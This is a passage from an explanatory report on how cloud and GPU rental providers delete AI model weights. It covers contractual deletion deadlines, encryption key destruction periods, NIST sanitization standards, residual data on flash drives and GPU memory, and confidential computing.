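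In clause 1.15 of its Service Terms, AWS (2026) promises to delete a customer's content after the account closes, "in accordance with the technical documentation applicable to the Services". The promise is binding, and the Service Terms override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict. But the clause sets no deadline. It leaves the timing to the documentation, and the account guide says when deletion will start but not when it will end. AWS can also change the agreement and its policies by posting a new version on its website.

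Clause 1.15 applies only after an account closes. For a file that the lab deletes during the contract, the closest thing to a promise is in AWS's data processing agreement. Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* includes an undated copy of the wording, which commits AWS to deleting customer data when the customer requests it through the service's own controls, but sets no deadline. Under the same wording, the customer can retrieve or delete its remaining data for 90 days after the contract ends, and must close all its accounts by the end of that period.

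If AWS still uses this wording, the two 90-day periods could run one after the other. If a lab ended its contract, waited 90 days to close its last account and deleted nothing itself, the post-closure period would end on day 180. Amazon would only then start its final deletion, whereas Microsoft promises to finish deleting by that day.

AWS has weaker terms for beta services, which include previews of new features and regions. A lab might well use a preview to try out new hardware. When AWS ends a preview, it may delete the customer's content or make it inaccessible, regardless of the main agreement. For a lab that wants its weights erased, losing access is worse because the lab can no longer send a request to delete them. AWS advises customers not to process sensitive data on previews unless it tells them otherwise.

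A lab that spends billions of dollars with Amazon has probably negotiated its own contract and could have asked Amazon to commit to a deletion date. If it didn't, Amazon's standard deletion terms would apply.

### Microsoft's 180 days at the end of a subscription

Except for free trials, Microsoft gives customers of its business cloud services 90 days to retrieve their data after a subscription ends. During that time, it keeps the data in an account with limited functions and sends several notices that deletion is coming. It then disables the account and deletes the data, including cached and backup copies. For what it calls in-scope services, it finishes within another 90 days, or 180 days in all. Microsoft describes this as a contractual commitment in its Product Terms.

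Microsoft's promise is clearer than Amazon's, and in one respect clearer than Google's. Its deadline explicitly includes backups, so a lab doesn't have to work out whether its checkpoints were ever backed up. The total is 180 days, 30 fewer than Google can take at the end of a contract.

The first half of the retention period carries more risk than the second. Microsoft keeps the account partly to let the customer extract its data, so a thief with the right password might be able to extract it too. At Amazon, the thief would have to reopen the account first, and the owner might notice. A lab can avoid the problem at either company by deleting its weights before the subscription ends.

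The limit also has two qualifications. First, it applies only to services that Microsoft's contract terms list as in scope, so a lab has to check the list for every service that has held its weights. For other services, Microsoft promises deletion after the retention period but doesn't state a deadline. Second, Microsoft commits to deleting data only from systems under its control. That would normally include its own data centers, but Microsoft also rents a large amount of computing from other companies. Whether it controls the drives in those companies' data centers would depend on its agreements with them.

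### Deleting a file from Azure

The 180-day limit starts when a subscription ends, so it doesn't cover a checkpoint that a lab deletes while still subscribed. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has its own soft delete and versioning settings, and how long the checkpoint can be restored depends on the storage service and how the lab has configured it.

Microsoft publishes a maximum retention period of 30 days for content, such as Word documents and emails, that a user or administrator deletes during a subscription to Microsoft 365, its office software suite. This limit doesn't apply to Azure. After that period, Microsoft describes the data as "commercially unrecoverable", which is a lower standard than making recovery impossible for a well-equipped attacker.

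The Microsoft 365 limit could still matter slightly to a lab, because Microsoft's definition of customer content includes passwords and encryption keys. If an employee has pasted the key to a storage account into a document, the 30-day limit applies to the document but not to the weights in the account.

### Custom models that nobody uses

Microsoft also has a rule written specifically for models. It applies to Azure AI Services, where customers can build custom versions of Microsoft's models or configure its services to their needs. Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the company may treat a custom model that has been inactive for 90 days as though the customer's subscription to it had expired. A model is inactive if, throughout the 90 days,

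- nobody has made a call to it
- nobody has modified it and it has no current access key
- the customer has not signed in to it.

All of these conditions must be met, so a single call every 89 days or a forgotten access key is enough to keep a model active.

If Microsoft treats the model as expired on the first possible day, and then applies its normal rules for an in-scope service, the limits add up to

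90 days of inactivity + 90 days of retention + 90 days for deletion = 270 days after the last use.

Microsoft can choose whether to delete unused models under this rule. A company therefore can't rely on the rule to remove models it has forgotten, or assume that a model it has set aside will still be there a year later.

The clause covers only models inside Azure AI Services, so it has little effect on a lab that rents machines from Microsoft and runs its own software on them. That lab's weights are ordinary files in storage. The clause matters more to the many companies that adapt a model through Azure and then stop using it.

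### Oracle, CoreWeave and other GPU rental companies

OpenAI also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Cerebras and TensorWave, and Anthropic from Nscale and Lambda. Each can set its own deletion terms, so a lab shouldn't assume that Microsoft's 180 days or Google's apply to any of them.

Very large contracts are usually governed by negotiated terms, which the companies rarely publish in full. Amazon's standard terms show what can go wrong if a lab doesn't negotiate. The lab needs a deadline for the company to finish deleting its data, as well as a commitment on how long the company will keep it. It also needs to know whether the deadline covers backups, and how to get its weights deleted if the company has suspended its access.

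A lab should also ask who owns the machines. The company that receives its deletion request may be reselling another company's computers and have to pass the request on. AWS's standard agreement prohibits customers from reselling its services, so a company would need Amazon's agreement to do so. If a lab does rent from a reseller, its contract binds the reseller but not the owner of the machines. The reseller can promise to delete data within 90 days, but it can keep that promise only if the owner has agreed to terms at least as strict.

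A long deadline is riskier with a company whose finances are uncertain, because the company could stop operating before it fulfills a promise to delete within 180 days. It is safest for the lab to delete its weights while it still has access and the provider still has staff. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX leave time for this, because either side has to give 90 days' notice.

### Comparison of the published limits

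The table doesn't include Oracle, CoreWeave or the other GPU rental companies. Their absence is not evidence that they publish no limits.

| Provider and event | Recovery period | Outer limit for deletion | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: file deleted from an S3 bucket without versioning | None | None in the S3 guide | No limit to locate; the guide describes only the delete request |
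| Amazon: file deleted from an S3 bucket with versioning | Until the lab or a lifecycle rule deletes the old version | None in the S3 guide | No limit to locate; the guide describes the delete marker |
| Amazon: account closed | 90 days | None; deletion starts after the 90 days | The contract promises deletion; the 90 days are in documentation |
| Amazon: AWS ends the contract under section 5.2(b) | The 30-day minimum does not apply | None in section 5.3(b) | Contract |
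| Microsoft Azure: file deleted during a subscription | Depends on the service and the lab's settings | The 180-day rule does not apply | Depends on the service |
| Microsoft Azure: subscription ended | 90 days | Day 180, for in-scope services | Contract, according to Microsoft |
| Microsoft Azure AI Services: custom model inactive for 90 days | 90 days, if Microsoft treats the model as expired | Day 270 after last use at the earliest expiry; none if Microsoft does not act | The contract has the inactivity rule; the total assumes an in-scope service |
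| Microsoft 365, not Azure: content deleted during a subscription | Not stated separately | Day 30 | Documentation |
| Google: file deleted from a bucket with the default setting | 7 days | Day 187 | Contract |

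## Destroying the encryption key in place of the data

A lab can avoid much of the wait for overwriting and backup expiry by destroying the key that decrypts a checkpoint. This makes every copy encrypted under that key unreadable, including copies the lab has forgotten or can't see. However, the largest clouds impose a waiting period before destroying a key, usually between a week and three months. The method also doesn't affect copies stored unencrypted or under a different key.

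### How envelope encryption works

Cloud storage services commonly use two levels of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the data, and a higher key encrypts the data key. A checkpoint goes through these steps:

1. The storage service splits the checkpoint into pieces and encrypts each piece with its own data key.
2. A separate key service encrypts each data key under the higher key.
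3. The storage service keeps the encrypted data keys with the pieces and discards the readable versions.
4. When the lab opens the checkpoint, the storage service sends the encrypted data keys to the key service. If the lab has permission, the key service decrypts them, and the storage service uses them to decrypt the pieces.

Amazon uses a single data key for a whole disk volume, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*.

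Once the key service destroys the higher key, step 4 fails for every piece. A common type of encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so destroying one is much easier than overwriting a 14-terabyte checkpoint on many drives. Backups also become unreadable if the provider copied the pieces in encrypted form, because those backups contain the encrypted data keys but not the higher key. A lab that controls the higher key can decide when to destroy it without relying on the provider.

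Anyone who finds the leftover pieces would have to guess a key. A 128-bit key has

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try every possible key. The realistic danger is that a copy of the key survives somewhere.

### Who can decrypt under each arrangement

*Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), by the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes arrangements ranging from letting the provider manage the keys to having the customer encrypt everything before upload. These arrangements differ in who can decrypt a leftover copy of the data and who can destroy the key.

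**Provider-managed keys** are the simplest choice. The provider creates the keys and uses them automatically, and the customer typically has no control over them. AWS, for example, doesn't let customers delete the keys it manages or owns. The provider's systems can decrypt a leftover checkpoint until the provider destroys the key or the data, so the lab has to rely on the provider's ordinary deletion process.

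**Customer-managed keys** usually sit in the provider's key service, but the lab decides who may use them and when to destroy them. At AWS, the higher keys are readable only while in use and only inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys. AWS doesn't allow anyone to export them in readable form, which makes it hard for an insider to steal them. But the provider's systems can still decrypt the checkpoint when they receive a request they accept as authorized, and the provider runs the software that checks authorization. NSA and CISA caution that customers can expect only limited assurance when the provider controls all the equipment that holds the keys.

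**An outside key manager** keeps the higher key away from the provider that stores the data. The lab can run the manager itself or rent it from another company. The provider needs the manager to decrypt each data key, so the lab can block new requests by disconnecting the manager. The provider's systems still hold the readable data key while using it.

With **encryption before upload**, the provider receives only encrypted files, and the lab keeps both the data keys and the higher key. An intruder who copies the files can't read them without also breaking into the lab's key system. NSA and CISA describe this method as incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because services other than storage generally need to read the data. It works well for archiving a checkpoint. To resume training from that checkpoint on rented accelerators, the lab has to decrypt it there, which puts readable weights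 back on the provider's hardware. The lab also loses much of the benefit if it runs its key system on machines rented from the same provider.

### Waiting periods for destroying a key

Cloud companies delay destroying keys so that customers can reverse a mistaken deletion. NSA and CISA warn that providers often don't guarantee that a deleted key is destroyed until several months later.

| Key service | Waiting period | When the lab chooses it |
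|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days; 30 by default | When it schedules the deletion |
| Google Cloud KMS | 30 days by default | When it creates the key |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days; 90 by default | When it sets the retention period for the vault that holds the key |

A lab that needs to destroy a key quickly can choose a seven-day wait on AWS when the need arises, although AWS warns that the wait may last up to 24 hours longer. With Google or Microsoft, the lab must have planned for quick destruction in advance.

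At Google, the key can outlast the waiting period. According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*, the status "destroyed" means that Google has started removing the key from its active systems and the customer can't recover it. The key material may remain in Google's systems for up to 45 more days. With the default setting, the longest total is

30 + 45 = 75 days.

The 45-day limit is less than half of the 180 days that Google allows for deleting data, but it comes from technical documentation, while the 180 days comes from a contract.

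AWS deletes the key and its metadata after the waiting period, but its instructions give no comparable limit on how long copies might remain in its own backups. The service keeps AWS keys in encrypted form in durable storage when they aren't in use, so a lab has good reason to ask how long backup copies last.

Some kinds of AWS key need extra work:

- **Keys copied to several regions.** AWS can start the waiting period for the original key only after it has deleted the last replica. The two waits add up to at least 14 days, or 60 with the default setting.
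- **Keys in CloudHSM**, a service in which the customer has its own cluster of hardware security modules. AWS makes a "best effort" to delete the key from the cluster but doesn't remove it from the cluster's backups. The lab has to find and delete every backup that might contain the key.
- **Keys in an outside manager.** Deleting the AWS entry has no effect on the outside key, so the lab must destroy that separately.

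Google also does not destroy an external key that the customer manages manually. If Google coordinates the key with the external key manager, it first destroys its own entry for the key and then sends the key manager a request to destroy the key.

A Microsoft feature called purge protection prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key during the retention period. Without it, an authorized user can do so. According to Microsoft, Azure Storage and most other services that use Key Vault require purge protection, so a lab with checkpoints in Azure Storage has to wait the full period. The lab can't change a vault's retention period after saving the setting. Microsoft also offers Managed HSM, a separate service for keys in hardware security modules, with the same 7-to-90-day range. Purge protection there is optional and off by default, according to the China edition of Microsoft's documentation.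 A lab should ask how long Microsoft keeps a purged key in its own backups.

The waiting period creates the same weakness as soft deletion. At Amazon, nobody can use a key that is awaiting deletion, but anyone with the right permissions, including a thief with a stolen password, can cancel the deletion and make the key work again. The lab should delete the files as well as the key. If the files were stored in a bucket without soft deletion or versioning, a thief who recovered the key would have no file to decrypt.

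A lab that is leaving AWS should schedule the deletion of its keys before closing its account. AWS says that closing an account makes the keys inaccessible, but that it never deletes a customer's key unless the customer has scheduled the deletion and the waiting period has ended. This seems to conflict with its account guide, where AWS says it deletes the account's contents after 90 days.

### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erasure

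The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidelines on erasing storage media. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), says that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives. Purging data means making recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques. Cryptographic erasure also suits drives that several customers share, since a provider can destroy one customer's key and leave the others' data readable.

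The draft advised organizations to consider the method when

- the data was encrypted before it reached the storage device, including any virtual copies
- they know where the keys are on the device and can erase those areas
- they can erase every copy of the keys that encrypted the data
- they can erase any higher keys that protect those keys
- they can identify and use the commands that carry out the erasure.

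Under the draft's definition, erasing the higher key counts as cryptographic erasure, which makes the method practical for envelope encryption. Chandramouli and Hibbard ruled out cryptographic erasure for purging a device if somebody had stored sensitive data on the device and not erased that data before turning on encryption. They also advised against relying on the method when backup copies of keys exist, unless the organization is highly confident about how and where those copies were kept.

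NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025. According to the announcement, this version expands the types of key that an organization may use and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the guidelines also require an encryption strength of at least 128 bits and detailed records of each erasure.

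These conditions suit a single encrypted drive better than a cloud, where the keys and the data are kept in different systems. The table applies the main conditions to the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Encrypted before storage? | Can the lab order the key's destruction? | Who must find every copy of the higher key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Yes, if the provider encrypts by default | No | The provider |
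| Customer-managed key in the provider's service | Yes, if encryption was on before the lab saved the checkpoint | Yes, subject to the waiting period | The provider, plus the lab if it imported the key |
| Outside key manager | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, in the outside manager | The lab or the company that runs the manager |
| Encryption before upload | Yes | Yes, without a provider's waiting period | The lab |

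With a provider-managed key, the provider may be able to meet all the conditions, but the lab can't start the erasure or choose its date.

A customer-managed key comes closer to meeting these conditions. Amazon's hardware security modules have passed testing under NIST's validation program, which is evidence that the condition on strength is met. The condition on copies is harder to meet, because the lab depends on the provider to clear the provider's own backups. Under Google's default settings, a key's status changes to "destroyed" on day 30, but the last copy should leave Google's systems by day 75, so a cautious lab would wait until day 75 to count the key as gone.

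With an outside key manager, the lab or a company it has chosen controls the backups of the higher key. Encryption before upload does the same for the data keys, and meets the conditions most easily. But a lab that keeps only one copy of a key could lose a model worth billions of dollars if that copy fails, so it will want backups. It then has to find and destroy each backup when it retires the model.

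### One key per training run or one per checkpoint

Suppose a lab trains the hypothetical trillion-parameter model for 90 days and saves four 14-terabyte checkpoints a day. It writes

4 × 90 = 360 checkpoints, and 360 × 14 TB = 5,040 TB.

The lab needs each intermediate checkpoint for only a day, but it wants to keep the final one.

If the lab uses one key for the whole run, destroying that key makes all 360 checkpoints unreadable, along with any logs or other files encrypted under it. This is a good way to clean up after a run, because it includes copies missing from the lab's list. The lab must first save the final checkpoint under a different key. At a hypothetical speed of 10 gigabytes a second, copying it would take

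14,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes.

The lab can't destroy the key until training ends. Until then, it has to delete old checkpoints in the ordinary way, and any leftover copies stay readable to anyone who can use the key.

If each checkpoint has its own key, the lab can destroy one checkpoint and keep the rest. It needs 360 keys and an accurate record of which key belongs to which checkpoint. It also needs to know how its training software saves files, because some software saves space by recording only what has changed since an earlier checkpoint. Destroying the earlier checkpoint's key would then make the later checkpoints unusable too.

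The next table shows when the waiting period would end for a checkpoint that the lab saved on day 1 and no longer needed on day 2.

| Key service and waiting period | One key per checkpoint | One key for the run |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, 7 days | Day 9 | Day 97 |
| AWS KMS, 30 days | Day 32 | Day 120 |
| Google Cloud KMS, 30 days | Day 32; key may remain until day 77 | Day 120; key may remain until day 165 |
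| Azure Key Vault, 90 days | Day 92 | Day 180 |

With separate keys and a seven-day wait at Amazon, about 28 checkpoints would have keys awaiting deletion at any time. With Google's default settings, as many as

4 × 75 = 300 checkpoints

could have keys that still exist somewhere in Google's systems. If the lab relied on ordinary deletion instead, Google's 180-day limit would allow copies of all 359 intermediate checkpoints to remain when training ends.

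On Google Cloud, the lab could instead create a new version of the same key for each checkpoint. Each version has its own key material, and Google destroys versions individually. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, an old version can still decrypt data while it is enabled, even after a newer one becomes the primary version. The lab would need to record the version numbers carefully, because destroying only the newest version would leave the older checkpoints readable.

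A compromise is probably better for most labs. The lab could encrypt intermediate checkpoints under a key that it replaces every week, and save the ones it wants to keep under a separate key. The 90-day run would need 13 weekly keys, and a checkpoint would wait at most about a week longer to be deleted than if it had its own key.

Nearly all of these delays are deliberate. Chandramouli and Hibbard estimated that the erasure itself typically takes a fraction of a second. If the lab encrypted its checkpoints before upload and held the only copies of the keys, it could make the checkpoint from day 1 unreadable on day 2 by destroying its key.

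### Copies that survive the key

Destroying a higher key doesn't immediately affect a data key that a machine is already using. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk volume to a rented machine at Amazon, the key service decrypts the volume's data key and sends it to the machine's Nitro hardware, which handles the disk encryption. The data key stays in memory for as long as the volume is attached, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*. If the lab makes the higher key unusable during that time, the machine can still read and write the disk until the volume is detached. The volume can't be attached again while the higher key is unusable. To cut off a training cluster, the lab must therefore detach the disks as well.

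Other keys survive because somebody made a copy. AWS never releases a higher key in readable form, but data keys do leave the key service, and a poorly written program could save one in a log or configuration file. NSA and CISA recommend automated scans for exposed keys in such places.

Imported keys carry a similar risk, because the lab may still have the original. Google lets a customer restore a destroyed key by importing the same key material again. On AWS, whether this works depends on the type of key. For the symmetric keys normally used to encrypt files, AWS ties each encrypted file to one entry in its key service, so a new entry with the same material can't decrypt the old files. For imported asymmetric keys (public and private pairs), a customer with the original material can create a working replacement. In either case, a lab that wants to meet NIST's condition on copies should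 destroy the original too.

Destroying the original key does not affect copies encrypted under a different key, and these are probably the easiest copies to miss. If a research group copies a checkpoint to its own bucket, the storage service may encrypt the new copy under that bucket's key. A copy on another company's cloud will normally have a different key as well.

The same problem can arise when a lab changes keys partway through a project. If it first stores a checkpoint under a provider-managed key and later re-encrypts it under its own, the old version may remain on the provider's drives or in its backups, still encrypted with a key the lab can't destroy. The lab can avoid this by using its own key from the first checkpoint.

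Destroying the key also leaves any readable copies of the weights usable. Accelerators need readable weights to train or run a model, at least while they calculate, so readable weights pass through the provider's machines every day. An insider or intruder who copies them then can keep using them after the lab destroys the key. Encrypting the weights before upload protects the archive, but neither that nor an outside key manager prevents this copying.

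### The risk of losing a model, and other costs

Destroying the wrong key could harm a lab more than leaving a checkpoint undeleted. AWS keeps no record of how many files a customer has encrypted under a key, so the customer has to estimate this from the key's past use. The deletion screen shows when each key was last used, but that date could mislead a lab about its archives, because the key to a finished model may go unused for a year if nobody needs to open the file.

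Google recommends disabling a key and watching for errors before destroying it. Any program that still depends on the key will fail, and the lab can then turn the key back on. Google advises keeping the key disabled long enough to cover infrequent jobs, such as quarterly ones, and warns that even these checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key. Destroying a key can also shut down services, and in some cases causes Google's systems to permanently delete the resources the key protected.

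Like soft deletion, the waiting period protects a lab against an intruder who tries to destroy its models. A lab could therefore set a seven-day wait for the keys to intermediate checkpoints and a longer one for the keys to models it wants to keep. Amazon also lets a lab set an alarm that warns it if anyone tries to use a key awaiting deletion.

After a break-in, a lab may need to keep keys it would otherwise destroy. NSA and CISA advise organizations to preserve the keys to encrypted evidence, because investigators can't read the evidence without them.

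The cost depends partly on the number of keys. AWS charges a monthly fee for each customer-managed key and limits how many a customer can have, which is one reason not to create a key for every checkpoint. Google doesn't charge for destroyed key versions. Running a key system also takes skilled staff. A dedicated hardware security module gives the lab more control, but NSA and CISA warn that the device can be a risk if the customer lacks the resources to manage it properly.

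If the provider already encrypts the data, switching from a provider-managed key to a customer-managed one should barely affect speed, since the main change is who controls the higher key. Encrypting the data before upload adds work for the lab's own machines. If one processor core could encrypt 2 gigabytes a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take it nearly two hours, but 1,000 cores sharing the work could finish in about 7 seconds. The lab would also lose features such as searching inside its files, which hardly matters for model weights.

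An outside key manager could cause longer delays. If it is offline when a training run crashes, the storage service can't decrypt the data keys for the last checkpoint, so the lab can't resume from that copy until the manager is back online.

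## What remains on drives and accelerators when the hardware goes back

When a lab gives up a rented machine, parts of its model may remain on the local drives, in main memory and in the accelerators' memory. A contract that allows 180 days for deletion gives little protection here, because the provider may give the machine to another customer much sooner. The lab therefore depends on how the provider cleans the machine between customers.

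### Virtual machines at AWS

On a virtual machine, a program called a hypervisor sits between the customer's software and the physical server. AWS also moves much of the security work onto separate hardware called Nitro Cards, which encrypt the local drives. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the keys are readable only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS's operators nor the customer's code can reach them.

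AWS destroys these keys when the lab stops or terminates the machine, and resets every block of local storage, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. The lab can't turn the encryption off or supply its own key. AWS is far more specific about local storage than about S3.

AWS's *Isolation on physical hosts* says that the hypervisor sets main memory to zero before giving it to another customer. That document covers AWS's virtual desktops. AWS probably does the same for machines with GPUs, but a lab should confirm it. Some AWS servers also encrypt main memory. On those with AWS's own Graviton processors, the keys last until the physical server restarts or loses power. That may be long after a customer has left, so zeroing still matters.

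The hypervisor also assigns GPUs to virtual machines. In its description of the Nitro System, AWS doesn't say whether it clears a GPU's memory before assigning the GPU to another customer.

AWS makes a firmer commitment to restricting its staff's access to customers' memory and drives than to cleaning them. In a slide presentation, AWS (2026) stated that its Service Terms include the access restrictions, whereas the cleaning steps appear only in documentation.

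### Bare-metal machines

On a bare-metal machine, the customer's software runs directly on the server. CoreWeave rents its machines this way because nearly all its customers use whole machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, while Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends bare metal as the best isolation for a single machine. But the provider has no hypervisor to clean up after the customer, and a malicious customer might alter the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, to spy on the next customer. On AWS's bare-metal machines, a security chip stops the main processors from changing firmware.

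NVIDIA offers data center operators a program called NICo that cleans bare-metal machines. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the process:

1. NICo restarts the machine with its own cleaning software and moves it back to the operator's network.
2. If the operator has turned on the check, NICo measures the startup software to detect tampering.
3. It sends each flash drive an erase command, with a setting that tells the drive to destroy its internal encryption key.
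4. It checks a firmware setting that requests the overwriting of main memory.
5. It cleans up the machine's high-speed network connection, restarts the machine and checks its inventory of parts.

If a flash drive fails to erase, NICo keeps the machine out of service, although the operator's checklist allows "an approved exception". The memory check is weaker because it passes if the setting has the right value, without examining the memory itself. An operator who wants more certainty can cut all power to the machine, which NVIDIA lists as an optional manual step.

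None of the steps mentions GPU memory. Cutting the power completely should clear it, because the memory soon loses its contents without power, but an ordinary restart may not. The GPU's driver or firmware may also clear the memory at startup, and a lab could ask the operator whether it does.

Not all rental companies use NICo, and their descriptions vary in detail. CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* describes its machines as "stateless entities, without any local data storage" that receive their configuration each time they start. This may mean only that nothing on the local drives is supposed to outlast a restart. CoreWeave doesn't explain there how it wipes memory or drives between customers.

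OpenStack's *Node cleaning* covers open-source software that any company can use to run a cloud. The software's express mode uses the erase command on modern flash drives that support it. On other drives it erases only the metadata, which includes the records of where files are, so a checkpoint on a hard drive would remain on the disk. *Bare Metal*, from the GPU marketplace Clore.ai, requires suppliers to wipe disks between rentals by any of four methods. One is a single overwrite with zeros, and another is TRIM, a command that marks data on a flash drive as no longer in use. Neither reliably erases a flash drive.

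### Why overwriting is unreliable on flash drives

A hard drive can write new data directly over old data, but flash memory has to erase a whole block, often containing hundreds of pages, before it can rewrite any page in it. When software overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page and updates its internal map to point there. The old version stays in the flash, where ordinary software can't read it, until the controller erases the block containing it. Bigtable and ShardStore free space in a similar way, but this process happens inside the drive, where the cloud provider's software can't control it.

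Drives also contain more flash than their advertised capacity, so that the controller always has spare blocks. Wei, Grupp and colleagues found 6 to 25 percent more in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011). At those percentages, a machine with 30 terabytes of local flash would have between 1.8 and 7.5 terabytes of hidden space. The 16-bit weights of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes.

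To test erasure methods, Wei and colleagues wrote recognizable patterns to drives, tried to erase them, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. In one experiment, they saved 1,000 small files and found up to 16 old copies of some.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Overwriting individual files, by 13 published methods and commercial software | Every method failed; between 4 and 75 percent of the contents remained |
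| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 gigabyte after 20 |
| The drive's built-in erase command | It worked reliably on four of the seven drives where the team could check the result |
| A strong magnetic field, which destroys hard drives | All the data remained on all seven chips tested |

One drive reported a successful erase when all its data was still there. Two others failed to erase their data unless their firmware had recently been reset, but they reported the failure.

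These drives are now very old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current models. But overwriting failed because the drives moved data around and kept spare blocks, and modern flash drives do the same. A lab that runs a file-shredding program on its checkpoints before returning a machine therefore probably gains very little.

Operators now use commands that make the controller erase all the flash, including the spare blocks, or destroy the key the drive uses to encrypt everything. Destroying the key is much faster, but Wei and colleagues warned that nobody could confirm it by taking the drive apart. AWS's design relies less on the drive's manufacturer because the Nitro Cards encrypt the data before it reaches the drive.

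### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST divides media sanitization into three levels:

- **Clear** means overwriting all the storage that a user can address, or resetting the device to its factory state. NIST (2015) describes it as protection against simple recovery techniques.
- **Purge** means making recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory. The drive often remains usable.
- **Destroy** means making recovery infeasible and the drive physically unusable.

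Clearing a flash drive can leave data in the spare blocks, because users can't address them. A provider should therefore purge a drive that has held model weights before reusing it. Cryptographic erasure can count as purging if it meets NIST's conditions on keys. If a drive no longer responds to commands, the provider has to destroy it, unless its data was encrypted and the key was kept elsewhere.

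The 2025 revision of NIST's guideline, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, removed the detailed instructions for most techniques. It refers readers instead to IEEE 2883, a standard that specifies methods for each type of drive and connection, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard their own organization has approved. According to a guide from the disposal company SK TES (2022, since updated), the revision no longer recognizes magnetic erasure. The guide also warns that shredding a flash drive may not be enough unless the pieces meet the size limits in IEEE 2883. A flash chip is small enough to pass through a coarse shredder intact.

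### Google's Disk Erase Policy

In an appendix to its data processing addendum, Google Cloud contractually commits to putting every decommissioned disk through its Disk Erase Policy before the disk leaves Google's premises. Under the policy, Google erases the disk in several steps, and at least two independent validators confirm that the erasure is complete. Google logs the result under the disk's serial number and can then reuse the disk. If the hardware is too damaged to erase, Google stores it securely until it can destroy it. Google also promises regular audits of each facility.

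The policy doesn't name an erasure method, so its wording fits both overwriting and Google's newer practice of destroying keys. It also applies only to disks that Google takes out of service. When a working drive passes from one customer to the next, the lab has to rely on Google's other protections, such as encryption.

Google Cloud says on its public deletion page that it tracks drives by barcode and crushes or shreds those that fail. The page predates Chandramouli and Hibbard's Revision 2 of the NIST guideline and still cites Revision 1, along with an older US Defense Department manual.

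### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU has a large global memory, which holds the model's weights, and much smaller areas of fast local memory for the numbers it is currently using. Researchers have recovered other users' data from both. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, lists several attacks that worked because a GPU hadn't cleared its memory before giving it to another program. The attackers needed only an ordinary user's access. Manufacturers have since fixed many of these flaws.

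The best-known recent case is LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPU local memory. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. One program filled the local memory with a known value, and another, running as a different user, copied out what it found. The second program recovered the known value on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later reported the flaw on some Imagination GPUs as well. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices weren't affected.

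On an AMD gaming GPU, the attacker could read about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of code. For a language model with 7 billion parameters and 33 layers, this added up to 181 megabytes per query. That was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answers to another user, although Sorensen and Khlaaf had first rewritten one of the chatbot's calculations to simplify the attack.

The attack is less dangerous to a lab's weights than to its users' conversations. Each query exposed about 80 megabytes of weights, less than 2 percent of the model. The attacker used those weights to identify a public model and could then download the rest, but an unreleased model wouldn't be available to download. The attacker also had to use the same GPU at the same time as the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large clouds were unlikely to share GPUs this way but couldn't confirm it. A lab that rents whole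 machines avoids the problem while it is using them.

AMD responded with a new operating mode that runs one process at a time and clears the GPU between processes. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the mode is off by default and may slow the GPU down. AMD released the fix for virtual machines on its MI300X data center GPU in May 2024, but not until June 2025 for the older MI210. These dates matter because some labs, including OpenAI under its contract with TensorWave, now rent AMD chips.

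The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* explains that a small program clears the local memory and registers, and finishes before the GPU starts any new task. This prevents a problem Sorensen and Khlaaf noticed in another driver, where an attacker's code could run just before the memory was cleared. An administrator can also start the program by hand, so a rental company could run it after each customer leaves. The program doesn't clear global memory, where most of the weights are.

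AMD disclosed a separate leak from global memory in February 2025. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* lists many of its consumer products as affected and its Instinct data center GPUs as unaffected. AMD fixed the flaw in Linux drivers. For a lab, this kind of leak would be the more serious one, because a GPU that has just served a model may have gigabytes of weights in global memory.

### What confidential computing protects

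Confidential computing tries to protect model weights while they are unencrypted for training or running the model. The processor runs the lab's virtual machine in an area that the provider's hypervisor can't read, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend this protection to the accelerator. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of how the machine is set up, which the lab's key manager can check before releasing the key to the weights.

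The GPU can provide this protection only with a trusted processor that has Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026). The system encrypts data as it travels between the processor and the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, even on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and that the hardware only controls who may read them. Encrypting the GPU's memory would slow every calculation too much.

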